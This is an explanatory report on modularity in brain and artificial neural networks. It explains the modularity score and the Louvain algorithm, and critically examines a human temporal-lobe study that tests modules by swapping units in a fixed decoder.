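# Testing whether modules found in neural networks carry shared semantic information

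## What a module is, and why finding one is not enough

Modularity is the idea that a complex system divides into parts whose elements interact mostly with one another. Neuroscientists have long applied this idea to the brain, and researchers now also apply it to artificial neural networks, which are computer models made of many simple connected elements and trained on data. In both fields, an algorithm usually divides the elements into groups based on how strongly they connect. This doesn't show what each group does, or whether it does anything, so researchers have to find that out separately.

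One approach to that question is to look at what the elements respond to. In *Micro-scale functional modules in the human temporal lobe*, Chapeton, Wittig and colleagues (2022) found that neurons in the same group carry more similar information about the category of a picture than neurons in different groups. The comparison combines ideas about networks with ideas about reading information out of neural activity.

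### Units, links and partitions

A unit is one element of a network. In a brain recording, it is a neuron, or an electrode if the equipment records only the pooled signal of many cells. In an artificial network, it can be an artificial neuron, a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in an image), or a feature that a second algorithm has learned to extract from the network's activity.

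A link joins two units and may have a strength. Some links are physical, such as a synapse or a trained connection weight, and others are statistical. Functional connectivity is a statistical dependence between the activities of two units, such as a correlation over time. A methods review, *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, stresses that this definition does not specify how the dependence arose. For example, two neurons that both respond to loud noises will show functional connectivity even if no signal passes between them.

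A partition assigns every unit in a network to exactly one group, and "module" here means only such a group. The many community detection algorithms look for partitions with dense links inside the groups and sparse links between them, but they differ in what they count as a community. The most common method gives each possible partition a score and searches for the highest. Betzel (2020), in *Community detection in network neuroscience*, points out that this method forces every unit into a module, even if it belongs in none, and does not let a unit belong to two.

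### The modularity score

That score is the modularity score, Q, which Newman and Girvan introduced in 2004. It is the share of links that fall within modules minus the share that chance would put there. For a network with m links, Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, write it as

Q = Σ [ eᵢ/m − (dᵢ/2m)² ], summed over all modules i,

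where eᵢ is the number of links inside module i and dᵢ is the total degree of its units (a unit's degree is the number of links it has). The squared term is the chance expectation. Cut every link in the middle and rejoin the 2m loose ends at random: a share dᵢ/2m of the ends belongs to module i, so the share of new links with both ends there is about (dᵢ/2m)². Where links have strengths, sums of strengths replace the counts.

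Take six units. Units a, b and c all link to one another, as do d, e and f, and a single link joins c to d. That makes seven links. Each triangle contains three of them and has a total degree of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so the partition into triangles scores

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 6/7 − 1/2 ≈ 0.357.

Other partitions of the same network do worse.

| Partition | Share of links inside modules | Chance share | Q |
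|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} {d, e, f} | 0.857 | 0.500 | 0.357 |
| {a, b} {c, d, e, f} | 0.714 | 0.592 | 0.122 |
| {a, b} {c, d} {e, f} | 0.429 | 0.347 | 0.082 |
| all six together | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| every unit alone | 0 | 0.173 | −0.173 |
| {a, b, d} {c, e, f} | 0.286 | 0.500 | −0.214 |

Six units can be partitioned in only 203 ways, so a computer can score them all. Networks of realistic size have far too many partitions for that, so researchers use shortcuts, the most popular of which is the Louvain algorithm. It starts with every unit in its own module. It then visits the units in random order, computes how Q would change if the unit moved into each of the other modules, and makes the move that raises Q the most. If no move raises Q, the unit stays where it is.

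Suppose the algorithm visits a first. Joining b would raise Q by 0.102 and joining c by only 0.082, because c has more links and chance alone would connect it more often, so a joins b. When the algorithm reaches c, joining {a, b} would raise Q by 0.163 and joining d by only 0.051, so c joins {a, b} and completes the first triangle. Once no single move raises Q, the algorithm collapses each module into one unit and repeats the procedure on the smaller network. Merging the two triangles would lower Q by 0.357, so the algorithm stops.

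### Why a partition proves little

This example is an easy case for the method because the modules are obvious. But as Chapeton and colleagues write, "optimizing modularity will always partition a network". The only result that would indicate no modules is a single module containing every unit, and that has the highest modularity only in special cases, such as a network in which every unit links to every other.

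In a circle of a hundred units, each linked to its two neighbours, every unit is in the same position, so there is no natural place to cut. But if the circle is cut into ten arcs of ten units, 90 of the 100 links stay inside the arcs, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance, and Q is 0.8. Units that are laid out in space and connect mainly to their neighbours will therefore produce a high Q whether or not there are boundaries between them.

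Chance has a similar effect. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, consider a network of 200 units in which each pair has a 2 per cent chance of a link, which gives about 400 links. Such a network can typically be divided into seven modules with about 36 internal links each, whereas an arbitrary division would give about 8. Their formula then puts Q at roughly 0.49, and by a common convention anything above 0.3 counts as evidence of a modular network. The score is high because chance spreads the links slightly unevenly. Any given partition is unlikely to benefit much from this, but there are so many partitions that some will, and the search finds one that does. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, report even higher scores for large random networks in which every unit has exactly three links. The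 best score for these is almost always between 0.667 and 0.790.

A network's Q is therefore meaningful only when compared with the Q that the same search method finds in comparable random networks. Random partitions of the same network are the wrong baseline because their average Q is below zero, as McDiarmid and Skerman show, so nearly any optimised partition will score higher.

If a network passes that comparison, there is reason to think it has more structure than chance would give it, but not yet that this particular partition is the right description. Good and colleagues consider a ring of 24 groups of five units, with every unit linked to all the others in its group and a single link joining each group to the next. The obvious partition, with each group as its own module, has a modularity of 0.8674, but merging neighbouring groups into 12 pairs raises it to 0.8712. There are two ways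 to pair the groups, which have no pair in common and, by symmetry, score the same.

The problem extends beyond the ring. In a network of 20 sparsely connected groups of similar size, merging any two groups lowers Q by at most 0.005, and the number of possible mergers grows exponentially with the number of groups. When Good and colleagues sampled high-scoring partitions of a bacterium's metabolic network, they found that the partitions differed mainly in their large modules: lumping together everything except the nine largest modules removed just 0.05 per cent of the average disagreement.

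The algorithms used to find modules add further uncertainty. *Heuristic Modularity Maximization Algorithms for Community Detection Rarely Return an Optimal Partition* (2023) compares eight of them on 80 networks. It reports that the average algorithm found a best-scoring partition for only 19.4 per cent of the networks, and that partitions with nearly the best score were often very different from the best one. Louvain also visits nodes in random order, so two runs on the same data can produce different modules. When an algorithm puts two units in the same module, the grouping may therefore reflect the network's structure or only one run of one algorithm. This uncertainty affects any test that compares units inside a module with units outside it.

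### Category information, tuning and decoders

Suppose we show a network pictures of people and places and record the responses of four units. Unit A's average response is 8 to people and 2 to places, unit B's is 7 and 3, unit C's is 5 and 5, and unit D's is 2 and 8. A unit's tuning is its pattern of average responses across categories. A and B have similar tuning, D has the opposite tuning to A, and C has no tuning for this distinction.

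Category information is what can be inferred about a stimulus's class from a unit's activity. It depends on the unit's average response to each class and on how much its responses vary around those averages. If A's responses to persons range from 0 to 16, a single response of 5 is very weak evidence of the class, while a unit that averages 5.5 for persons and 4.5 for places but hardly varies can distinguish the two very well.

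A decoder is a classifier that learns to predict the category from the activity of a set of units. A linear decoder multiplies each unit's activity by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. For A, B and D, suitable weights would be +1, +1 and −1. The average sum is then 8 + 7 − 2 = 13 for persons and 2 + 3 − 8 = −3 for places, and a threshold of 5 lies halfway between. A new picture that produces responses of 6, 8 and 4 gives a sum of 10, so the decoder classifies it as a person. Researchers choose the weights on one set of pictures and measure accuracy on held-out pictures. With two equally common categories, guessing is right half the time.

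If A and D have the same scatter, they carry equal amounts of category information, but in different forms. If D's activity replaces A's as input to the decoder, the +1 weight will push the sum in the wrong direction. Two sets of units can therefore give equal accuracy even if their tuning is very different.

### Three claims about the same module

People who say that a network "has a module for" something can mean that some of its units connect densely to one another, that these units carry similar category information, or that they jointly perform an identifiable computation, which makes them a functional circuit. These claims are easy to confuse, but none of them guarantees another.

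Even in a very simple network, densely linked groups do not necessarily specialise in different functions. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built networks from two densely wired groups of 100 artificial neurons and varied the number of connections between the groups. Each group received one handwritten digit, and the network had to report one digit or the other depending on whether both were odd or both even. The groups needed to exchange only one bit, so each could specialise in its own digit. With about 18 per cent of the possible cross-connections present, Q was 0.35, almost the score of the two triangles above, but the groups showed little or no specialisation. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two equal modules.

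This is a toy network with physical connections, so one should not apply its thresholds to brain recordings or large models. But it does refute the general inference that densely linked groups of units must have separate functions. The later version of the work, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), reaches the same conclusion across several architectures.

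A group of neurons can just as easily carry information without computing anything from it. While designing their measures, Béna and Goodman found that retraining a group's whole output layer to name a digit worked very well even when the group's own recurrent connections were random and untrained. The digit was readable because the input was still present in the group's activity. They got round this by forcing the output through a bottleneck of five neurons. Units can also take part in the same computation while carrying different information. A circuit that checks whether two digits are both odd needs some units that track the first digit and others that track the second.

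Comparing units within and across modules tests the claim that units in a module carry similar information. A decoder trained on one module is given held-out activity in which units have been swapped, either with others from the same module or with units from another. If accuracy drops less after swaps within the module, units in the same module carry more similar category information than units in different modules. The test assumes that units within a module are densely linked, because the partition supplied the modules. It doesn't show whether they compute something together, which requires interventions such as ablation, the removal of units to see what the network can no longer do.

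Work on language models often moves between these claims. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an algorithm to find groups of neurons and gives them names such as "Algorithmic Programming". That group splits into several narrower ones when the number of modules goes from 10 to 20. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied 46 tasks and report that those sharing a brain network in humans also recruit overlapping neurons in the models. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, applied the Louvain algorithm to the components of three Llama-type models and found groups with distinct mixtures of skills. But further training of the group matched to a skill gave no clear advantage over training a random set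 of components of the same size. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) points out that showing two functions activate different populations is not enough to show that they rely on separable machinery.

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal structure, often present their results as circuits, which list a set of units and describe what they do together. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that the activity of individual neurons is often not enough to show how a system computes. This gives researchers a reason to study groups of neurons, but a mistaken grouping can lead to a mistaken explanation. A check that needs only recorded activity and category labels could expose a doubtful grouping before anyone builds an explanation on it.

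## The experiment on the human temporal lobe

The temporal lobe runs along the side of the brain and helps people recognise what they see. Researchers have long disagreed about whether it stores information on categories such as faces and places in specialised areas or across the whole region. Chapeton and colleagues studied the question at a much finer scale and with a different test.

### The dispute over faces and places

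The dispute grew out of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In *Functionally localized representations contain distributed information*, Blauch, Aminoff and Tarr trace it to a 1997 paper by Kanwisher and colleagues, who found a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe that responded more to faces than to other pictures and named it the fusiform face area. Epstein and Kanwisher proposed a similar area for places in 1998, and Downing and colleagues proposed one for body parts in 2001.

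Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues challenged this view in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (2001). They scanned six people who were looking at pictures of faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense images. They then split each person's scans into two halves and compared the patterns of response across voxels, the small blocks that make up a brain image. They counted a comparison as correct if, for example, the pattern for chairs in one half resembled the pattern for chairs in the other half more than it resembled the pattern for shoes. The method was correct 96 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

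They then excluded every voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two categories being compared, and accuracy fell only to 94 per cent. With only the small region that responded most strongly to faces, they could still identify the category with 83 per cent accuracy. They concluded that both weak and strong responses carry category information, and that the representations of different categories overlap across a wide stretch of cortex.

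Spiridon and Kanwisher ran a similar study in 2002 with more varied pictures. According to Blauch and colleagues, this study also found some information about a category outside the areas that responded most strongly to it. But when the same number of voxels was used everywhere, the face area was much better at separating faces from other things than at separating objects from houses. Spiridon and Kanwisher took this as support for specialised areas.

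Later simulations cast doubt on both conclusions. Cowell and Cottrell trained a single model on six of the picture categories and obtained results consistent with both studies, although the model had no specialised mechanism for any category. Blauch and colleagues took an existing network trained only to tell people's faces apart, showed it scenes, objects and body parts, and trained a decoder on 4,096 units in a late layer. The decoder separated scenes from objects without error. A region specialised for faces can therefore still contain plenty of information about objects.

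In both studies, the researchers had measured how much category information a region contains. Chapeton and colleagues wanted to know whether neighbouring neurons carry that information in a similar form, which accuracy alone cannot show. They were also interested in smaller structures, about a millimetre wide, whereas Haxby and colleagues used brain images with slices 3.5 mm thick.

These structures are cortical columns. The clearest examples are in the part of a rodent's cortex that receives touch signals from the whiskers, where the columns are visible under a microscope. Neurons in one column have similar tuning and connect more densely to one another than to neurons in other columns, so grouping neurons by anatomy, connections or responses gives the same groups. In the monkey temporal lobe, neurons in a column respond to similar but not identical features. In humans, almost all the good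 evidence for columns came from the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes.

### From voltages to modules

The recordings came from eight people with drug-resistant epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures, and the researchers added small square arrays in the anterior middle temporal gyrus, a fold on the outer side of the temporal lobe. Two patients each received one 4 mm wide array of 96 electrodes, and the other six each received two 3.2 mm wide arrays of 64 electrodes, for a total of 14 arrays. This part of the lobe is some way from the underside that Haxby and colleagues scanned, so the experiment could not settle the dispute about the face area itself.

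The units here are electrodes, each of which records a local field potential, a voltage that pools the activity of many cells around its tip. The researchers selected 20 five-second blocks with few artefacts from each recording session and measured the links between electrodes with conditional Granger causality.

This method uses one electrode's past to predict another's future. To measure the link from electrode Y to electrode X, the researchers first predict X from its own past and the past of every other electrode except Y. Then they add Y's past and predict X again. The strength of the link is

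F = ln(variance of the errors without Y / variance of the errors with Y).

If adding Y does not improve the prediction, the variance of the errors stays the same and F is 0. If adding Y reduces the variance from 1.0 to 0.9, F is about 0.105. Because the prediction also includes the other electrodes, a third electrode that drives both X and Y should not create a false link between them, though a source outside the array still could. The researchers removed every link that did not differ significantly from zero, which left about 26 per cent of the possible links.

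They could have partitioned each session separately, but then they would have had to work out which module on Monday corresponded to which module on Wednesday. Instead, they stacked the sessions as layers of one network and joined each electrode to itself in the next layer. The score they maximised is an extension of the modularity score:

Q = (1/μ) Σ [ (Aᵢⱼₛ − γPᵢⱼₛ) δₛₜ + δᵢⱼ ωⱼₛₜ ] δ(cᵢₛ, cⱼₜ),

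where the sum runs over all electrodes i and j and all sessions s and t. A is the strength of a link, P is the strength expected by chance, c is the module of an electrode in a given session, and μ is the total weight of all links. Each δ equals 1 if its two subscripts or arguments match and 0 if they don't. The first part inside the square brackets is therefore the familiar comparison of links with chance, made within one session. The second part adds a reward, ω, each time an electrode stays in the same module from one session to the next. The setting γ, which the researchers left at 1, influences how large the modules are.

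The researchers searched for the best partition with a version of the Louvain algorithm, which they ran 500 times on each array because its results vary between runs. The arrays divided into about six modules on average. For comparison, they built 500 random networks per array by swapping links between electrodes while preserving the number of links into and out of each electrode.

| Measure, averaged over 14 arrays | Real networks | Random networks |
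|---|---|---|
| Modularity score (Q) | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Correlation between successive partitions | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Share of electrodes that stay in their module | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Module diameter | 1.31 mm | 2.37 mm |
| Compactness (1 = no gaps or intruders) | 0.89 | 0.35 |

The modules are clearly not a product of the search alone, but the gap in Q is harder to interpret than it would be for a single session. The researchers shuffled each session's links separately, which destroyed the resemblance between sessions as well as the modules. Q includes a reward for stability, which the real data could gain with little loss of fit because the same partition could suit every session, unlike in the random data. Some of the difference between 0.45 and 0.27 may therefore come from links that stay similar over several days. The strengths of the real links had an average correlation of 0.7 between sessions.

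The random networks also have no spatial structure. As the circle of a hundred units showed, elements that connect mainly to their neighbours will give a high Q and compact modules even if the sheet has no natural boundaries. The 1.3 mm diameter may therefore not reflect real divisions in the cortex either. Chapeton and colleagues define it as twice the root-mean-square distance of a module's electrodes from its centre. Dividing a small array into six round pieces of equal size would give a diameter of about 1.0 mm, and dividing a large one the same way would give about 1.3 mm, regardless of the cortex underneath. The researchers found no systematic difference between the two sizes of array, which counts against this explanation, but only two of the 14 arrays were large. They also varied γ and ω and found the module size fairly stable.

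### Reading the category from a module

Five of the patients, with ten arrays between them, did the picture task. They saw 240 images, 60 each of famous people, famous places (such as the Eiffel Tower), animals (such as a raccoon) and man-made objects (such as a hammer). Each image appeared for half a second, and the patient pressed one of four arrow keys to give its category. Patients answered correctly on 88 to 97 per cent of the trials, typically in about a second.

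In this part of the experiment, the units are single neurons. The researchers identified 1,034 of them over ten sessions by separating their spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire. They assigned each neuron to the module of the electrode that recorded it. This gave 75 modules with at least two neurons each. The median module had eight neurons and the largest had 34.

These neurons fired slowly, at about 1.5 spikes per second, so a typical neuron would produce fewer than two spikes in the period the decoder used. The decoder was a logistic regression, a linear decoder that converts weighted sums into probabilities. Its inputs were each neuron's firing rate in 18 overlapping windows between 0.1 and 1.2 seconds after the image appeared. A module of eight neurons therefore gave the decoder 144 inputs, while one run through the pictures gave it at most 240 examples. A decoder with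 so many inputs can easily memorise its examples, so the researchers set aside a quarter of the training trials and used them to decide when to stop training.

They measured accuracy by twenty-fold cross-validation, dividing the trials into twenty parts and testing the decoder on each part after training it on the other nineteen. In 26 of the 75 modules, the decoder was significantly more accurate than decoders trained on shuffled category labels. At the threshold they used, about four modules would show a significant difference in either direction by chance alone.

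About a third of the modules carried detectable category information. This could mean that only some modules deal with categories. But accuracy also tended to be higher in modules with more neurons, and Chapeton and colleagues saw a less interesting possible explanation. Neurons that respond to categories may be scattered at random through the cortex, and a module with many neurons is more likely to include some of them.

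### The two swaps

To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers trained a decoder on one module, fixed its weights and tested it on held-out activity from different neurons.

For the within-module swap, they shuffled the labels of the neurons inside the module, so that weights meant for one neuron applied to another's activity. They did this 100 times and averaged the accuracy. For the across-module swap, they fed the same decoder activity from a different module on the same array. If the other module had more neurons than the decoder needed, they drew a random subset, and if it had fewer, they used some neurons more than once.

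A decoder can still work after a swap only if the replacement neurons respond in roughly the same way as the originals. Timing matters here because each neuron has separate weights for each of the 18 time windows. A neuron that responds early to faces is therefore a poor substitute for one that responds late to them, even if their average responses to each category are identical.

In the article's example module, the within-module swap reduced accuracy but left it well above chance. The across-module swap reduced it almost to chance, although the researchers had chosen a second module whose own accuracy was similar. The same difference appeared across the whole example session (t(41) = 5.2) and across all comparisons from all arrays (t(297) = 9.7).

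A t value is the average difference divided by its standard error. The number in brackets is the degrees of freedom, which in this kind of test is one less than the number of differences. There were therefore 298 differences, but only 75 modules. The methods section describes a test in which each module contributes one within-module score and one across-module score, which would give at most 74 degrees of freedom.

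The example session suggests that the analysis used ordered pairs of modules. Pairing each of its seven modules with the other six gives 42 ordered pairs, which matches the 41 degrees of freedom. The larger figure is also consistent with this, since 75 modules spread evenly over 16 recordings would give about 277 ordered pairs, and an uneven spread would give more.

These pairs are not independent. With seven modules, the within-module score of each would enter the calculation six times, and one unusual module could affect twelve of the 42 pairs. A t-test that treats the pairs as independent will exaggerate how certain the result is.

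Chapeton and colleagues also ran a more cautious test. For each array in each session, they averaged the difference over all the modules, which left 16 values, and obtained t(15) = 3.1 with p = 0.007. This should carry more weight than the t of 9.7. It still supports the finding, and the average difference is not small, at nearly 0.8 times the standard deviation of the 16 values. But those values come from only five people, some of whom contributed two arrays or several sessions. The arrays recorded almost entirely different neurons on different days, which makes the sessions more independent, but they still sampled the same patches of cortex.

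### Keeping the partition separate from the test

The swaps would prove nothing if the partition had come from the same responses that the decoder used. If the researchers had shown the patients faces and places, grouped the neurons that responded alike, and then tested whether neurons in the same group responded alike, the test would have succeeded for any brain.

Chapeton and colleagues avoided this by finding the modules with field potentials and testing them with spikes. They also selected the five-second blocks without regard to when a picture or any other event occurred. Most of the blocks came from different sessions than the picture task, although four sessions served both purposes. The two signals come from the same electrodes, so they are not completely independent, but nothing in the procedure for finding modules selected for similar responses to categories.

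If the photographs of places had been brighter than those of people, a decoder could also have learned to tell them apart by brightness. The researchers therefore converted all the images to grey, blurred them slightly, and balanced the set for luminance, contrast and spatial frequency, which is the amount of fine or coarse detail. Haxby and colleagues had dealt with the same problem by checking that responses to photographs could be used to identify the category of line drawings, and the reverse. Their check is in some ways stronger because it shows that the information carries over to a new kind of picture, whereas balancing removes only differences in the properties that the researchers thought to balance.

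The arrow keys are another possible source of information. The four options appeared at the four edges of the screen, each next to its key. If a category kept the same position throughout, the patient would look in the same direction and press the same key for all its pictures. The decoder used activity up to 1.2 seconds after the image appeared, by which time many patients had already answered. In the example session, decoders for five of the seven modules were already above chance half a second after the image appeared, about half the usual response time. This makes a purely motor explanation less likely, but the overall accuracy scores, and the swaps that depend on them, also used the later activity.

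### Neighbours, electrodes and boundaries

Neurons in the same module are usually closer together than neurons in different modules. If tuning changed gradually across the cortex, nearby neurons would be more similar than distant ones wherever an algorithm placed the module boundaries. The within-module swap would then do less damage than the across-module swap, even though the cortex had no modules in any interesting sense.

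The researchers selected electrodes on module boundaries that each had one nearest neighbour inside the module and another outside it. Both neighbours were the same distance away, so a gradual change would affect them equally. The links to the inside neighbours were stronger (t(13) = 5.4). This part of the result is not very informative, because the algorithm had placed the boundaries to keep strong links inside modules.

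The spikes provide better evidence, since the algorithm never used them. The responses of neurons on a module's boundary correlated more strongly with those of neighbours inside the module than with those of neighbours outside it (t(20) = 3.4, p = 0.003). Suitable neurons were scarce, so this comparison covers only 21 modules from five arrays. It shows that the boundaries correspond to something in the behaviour of single neurons. However, it measures how similarly neurons respond from trial to trial, and two neurons can rise and fall together because the patient is more alert on some trials than on others. The test therefore does not isolate category information, although it does match inside and outside neighbours for distance. The swaps measure category information but are not matched for distance. Restricting them to neighbours at equal distances would have done both, though there may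 have been too few neurons to make this feasible.

Links within modules relied relatively more on fast activity, between 70 and 150 cycles per second, and links between modules relied more on activity below 16. Chapeton and colleagues suggest that the brain may use fast signals for local processing and slow ones to combine information from different places. But they compared all the links within modules with all the links between them, regardless of length, so here too the difference may only reflect distance, since fast signals travel less far.

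The swaps have a problem at the smallest distances that the boundary test avoids. One electrode often records several neurons, and all of them automatically go into the same module. In the example session, the seven modules had between 7 and 34 neurons each, with a median of 23, which requires at least 124 neurons. Even the larger arrays had only 96 electrodes, so many of these neurons must have shared an electrode.

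Neurons at the same electrode tip are immediate neighbours and may be alike for that reason alone. A researcher sorting spikes can also mistake the spikes of one neuron for those of two, and the two supposed neurons will then have very similar tuning. The researchers checked how well they had isolated each neuron, which limits this error but cannot exclude it. Either effect would make swaps within a module look less damaging, whether or not the partition reflected shared semantic information. The simplest remedy would be to allow swaps only between neurons from different electrodes.

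Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support for the idea that the temporal lobe has structure at this scale. In *Mesoscale functional organization of face and body areas in the macaque brain*, they combined recordings of single cells with fMRI at a resolution of about 0.6 mm, and found subdivisions inside areas that earlier work had treated as single regions for faces, bodies or objects. This makes the modules of Chapeton and colleagues more plausible but doesn't test them, because the evidence comes from monkeys and from areas defined by what they respond to. It also suggests that both sides of the older dispute could be partly right, since a region that responds more strongly to faces overall might contain smaller parts that respond more strongly to other things.

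All the patients had epilepsy, and the arrays were in tissue that surgeons expected to remove. The researchers chose areas that looked normal, on average 19 mm from the nearest electrode that had picked up epileptic activity, but they acknowledge they cannot be certain the tissue was healthy.

### The missing comparison with random groups

Chapeton and colleagues compared the modularity score with what random networks would produce, but the main article reports no equivalent comparison for the swaps. The obvious one is a random-partition baseline, which would involve assigning the same neurons at random to groups of the same sizes as the real modules, running both swaps again, and measuring the difference.

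It can easily be above zero, even though random groups have nothing in common. For example, in groups of eight neurons, a few neurons might respond to faces and the rest to nothing in particular. By chance, one group has three face neurons and another has only one. The decoder for the first group gives a high weight to its three face neurons and almost no weight to the other five.

After a random shuffle within the group, each face neuron has a three in eight chance of landing on a useful weight, so on average 9/8, or about 1.1, of them do. If the activity comes from the second group instead, the average is only 3/8, or about 0.4. The within-module swap therefore does less damage, even though the groups were formed at random. Groups with no face neurons do not cancel this out, because their decoders already perform at chance and neither swap can make them much worse.

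This is close to the explanation that the swaps were meant to rule out, that category neurons are scattered at random and some modules contain more of them by chance. For the example module, the researchers guarded against it by choosing a partner with similar accuracy. The degrees of freedom suggest that the overall tests used every pair, including pairs whose second module carried no detectable category information. Replacing informative neurons with uninformative ones will ruin a decoder's accuracy, but this doesn't show that the two modules carry different kinds of information.

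Small modules add to the problem because a random shuffle leaves one neuron in its original place on average, whatever the module's size. A baseline that randomly partitions the neurons into groups of the same sizes would include all these effects. Without it, the t(15) of 3.1 shows that swaps within modules do less damage than swaps across them, but not how much of that difference is due to the partition itself.

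## What swapping units measures, and how to run it fairly

If swapping units within a module reduces a decoder's accuracy less than swapping units across modules, units in the same module must be alike in some way. A short calculation shows how they are alike and why groups of unrelated units can pass the test.

### The procedure

1. Take a partition of the network that does not depend on the responses used in the test.
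2. Record every unit's activity for many stimuli from known categories, and divide the trials into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Choose a module, A, with n units. Train a linear decoder on its training trials, then fix the weights and the threshold.
4. Measure the decoder's accuracy on the held-out trials with every unit in its own place.
5. For the within-module swap, shuffle the unit labels inside A at random, so that each weight multiplies the activity of whichever unit now has its label. Apply the same shuffle to every held-out trial and measure accuracy. Repeat with new shuffles, for example 100 times, and take the average.
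6. For the across-module swap, choose another module, B, draw n of its units in random order, and feed their activity to A's decoder. Again repeat and average.
7. Subtract the across-module average from the within-module average. Do this for every ordered pair of modules.

The decoder must keep its original weights. If researchers retrained it on the new units, its accuracy would show how much category information those units carry, not whether they carry it in the same form as the original units.

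Shuffling neuron identities is an older technique. *Using Matrix and Tensor Factorizations for the Single-Trial Analysis*, for example, uses it to remove information about which neuron fired while keeping information about when it fired.

### What the swaps compare

Chapeton and colleagues describe the swaps but do not derive what the swaps measure. The derivation below is original to this report and uses a deliberately simple model.

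Suppose there are two equally common categories, people (s = +1) and places (s = −1), and unit i of module A responds with

rᵢ = aᵢs + noise.

The noise is independent from unit to unit and has standard deviation σ. Unit i's tuning, aᵢ, is positive if the unit prefers people and negative if it prefers places, and its size is the strength of the preference. The decoder gives unit i the weight aᵢ and answers "person" if the weighted sum is above zero. When all units are equally noisy, no other linear decoder does better.

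The part of the sum that depends on the category is the decoder's signal. With every unit in place, it equals Σaᵢ², and the noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√(Σaᵢ²). The accuracy is

Φ(signal / noise),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

After a shuffle, the weight aᵢ multiplies the response of some other unit. Over many shuffles, it meets each of the n units equally often, so it contributes aᵢ times the average tuning, ā. Adding up all n weights gives the average signal after a within-module swap:

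n · ā².

If the activity comes from module B, whose average tuning is b̄, the same reasoning gives

n · ā · b̄.

The noise does not change, because the weights are the same and the new units are just as noisy. Both results are cases of a general rule about random permutations. In *An Introduction to Permutation Processes (version 0.5)*, Han (2024) traces this rule to a 1951 paper by Hoeffding. *Moments of Magic Squares* (2026) gives it in the product form used here.

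The difference between the two signals is n·ā(ā − b̄), so the test compares the average tuning of the two modules. It does not compare how much category information each module carries, which Σaᵢ² determines.

This holds even if the decoder's weights differ from aᵢ, as they often do in real decoders. For example, an untuned unit can get a weight because it helps cancel noise it shares with a tuned one. With an average weight w̄, the signals become n·w̄·ā and n·w̄·b̄, so the comparison is still between ā and b̄. In the temporal lobe experiment, the weights also varied over time, so the test compared one module's average time profile with another's.

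### A worked example

Module A has eight units, four with a tuning of 1 and four with a tuning of 0.5, and σ is 2. The average tuning is 0.75 and Σaᵢ² is 5. Module B also has eight units, with an average tuning of 0.1.

| Activity fed to A's decoder | Average signal | Noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's units, each in its own place | 5.0 | 4.47 | 87% |
| A's units, shuffled | 4.5 | 4.47 | 84% |
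| B's units | 0.6 | 4.47 | 55% |

The shuffle costs little because all of A's units prefer people. The only loss comes from giving some large weights to weakly tuned units. Individual shuffles differ slightly in their signal. According to a formula by Wald and Wolfowitz, which *Moments of Magic Squares* also gives, the variance of the signal is

Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bⱼ − b̄)² / (n − 1),

with the a values in place of the b values for a within-module swap. Here that gives a standard deviation of only 0.19, so the accuracy at the average signal is almost the same as the average accuracy.

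B could instead have four units with a tuning of 2.5 and four with a tuning of −1, which gives it the same average tuning as A, 0.75. B's own decoder would be right more than 99 per cent of the time, so B carries far more category information than A, and half its units have the opposite preference. But A's decoder is about 83 per cent accurate on B's activity, almost the same as after a shuffle within A, so anyone looking only at A's decoder would conclude that the two modules were alike.

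### Units with opposite preferences

If we reverse the sign of two of the strongly tuned units and two of the weakly tuned ones in module A, these four units respond more to places than to people. The decoder reverses their weights to match, so its accuracy without a swap is still 87 per cent. But the average tuning is now zero, and accuracy after a within-module swap falls to chance, 50 per cent, because a weight fitted to a unit that responds more to people is now as likely to be applied to one that responds more to places.

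The across-module swap also gives 50 per cent, however B is tuned, because A's average weight is zero. The difference is therefore zero, even though all eight units distinguish people from places just as well as before.

The result also becomes less precise. The standard deviation of the signal rises from 0.19 to 1.9, so the accuracy after a single shuffle typically falls between about 34 and 66 per cent. The average of 100 shuffles still has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

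Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the sign means. A neuron that fires more for people affects the cells it connects to differently from one that fires less for people, so it is reasonable to treat the two as dissimilar. In some artificial units, however, the sign is an arbitrary result of training, and a test that depends on it will miss real similarity.

An obvious repair is to use the training trials to find each unit's preference and then, in every module, reverse the units that prefer places. Accuracy after a within-module swap would return to 84 per cent. But with only two categories, tuning can differ only in sign and strength, so once every unit has the same sign, the test compares the average strength of tuning in A and B. That is close to comparing how much information they carry, which the test was meant to go beyond. With more categories, the repair leaves more to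 compare, because reversing a unit that responds only to people doesn't produce one that responds only to places, but there is no obvious rule for deciding which units to reverse.

### Why unrelated units can pass

Researchers usually run the test in both directions, with A's decoder on B's activity and with B's decoder on A's. Adding the two differences in signal gives

n·ā(ā − b̄) + n·b̄(b̄ − ā) = n(ā − b̄)².

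Averaged over both directions, the signal after within-module swaps minus the signal after across-module swaps is a square, so it cannot be negative for any partition, including a random one. A positive difference in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a partition is meaningful. A small negative difference is still possible, because accuracy is not exactly proportional to signal.

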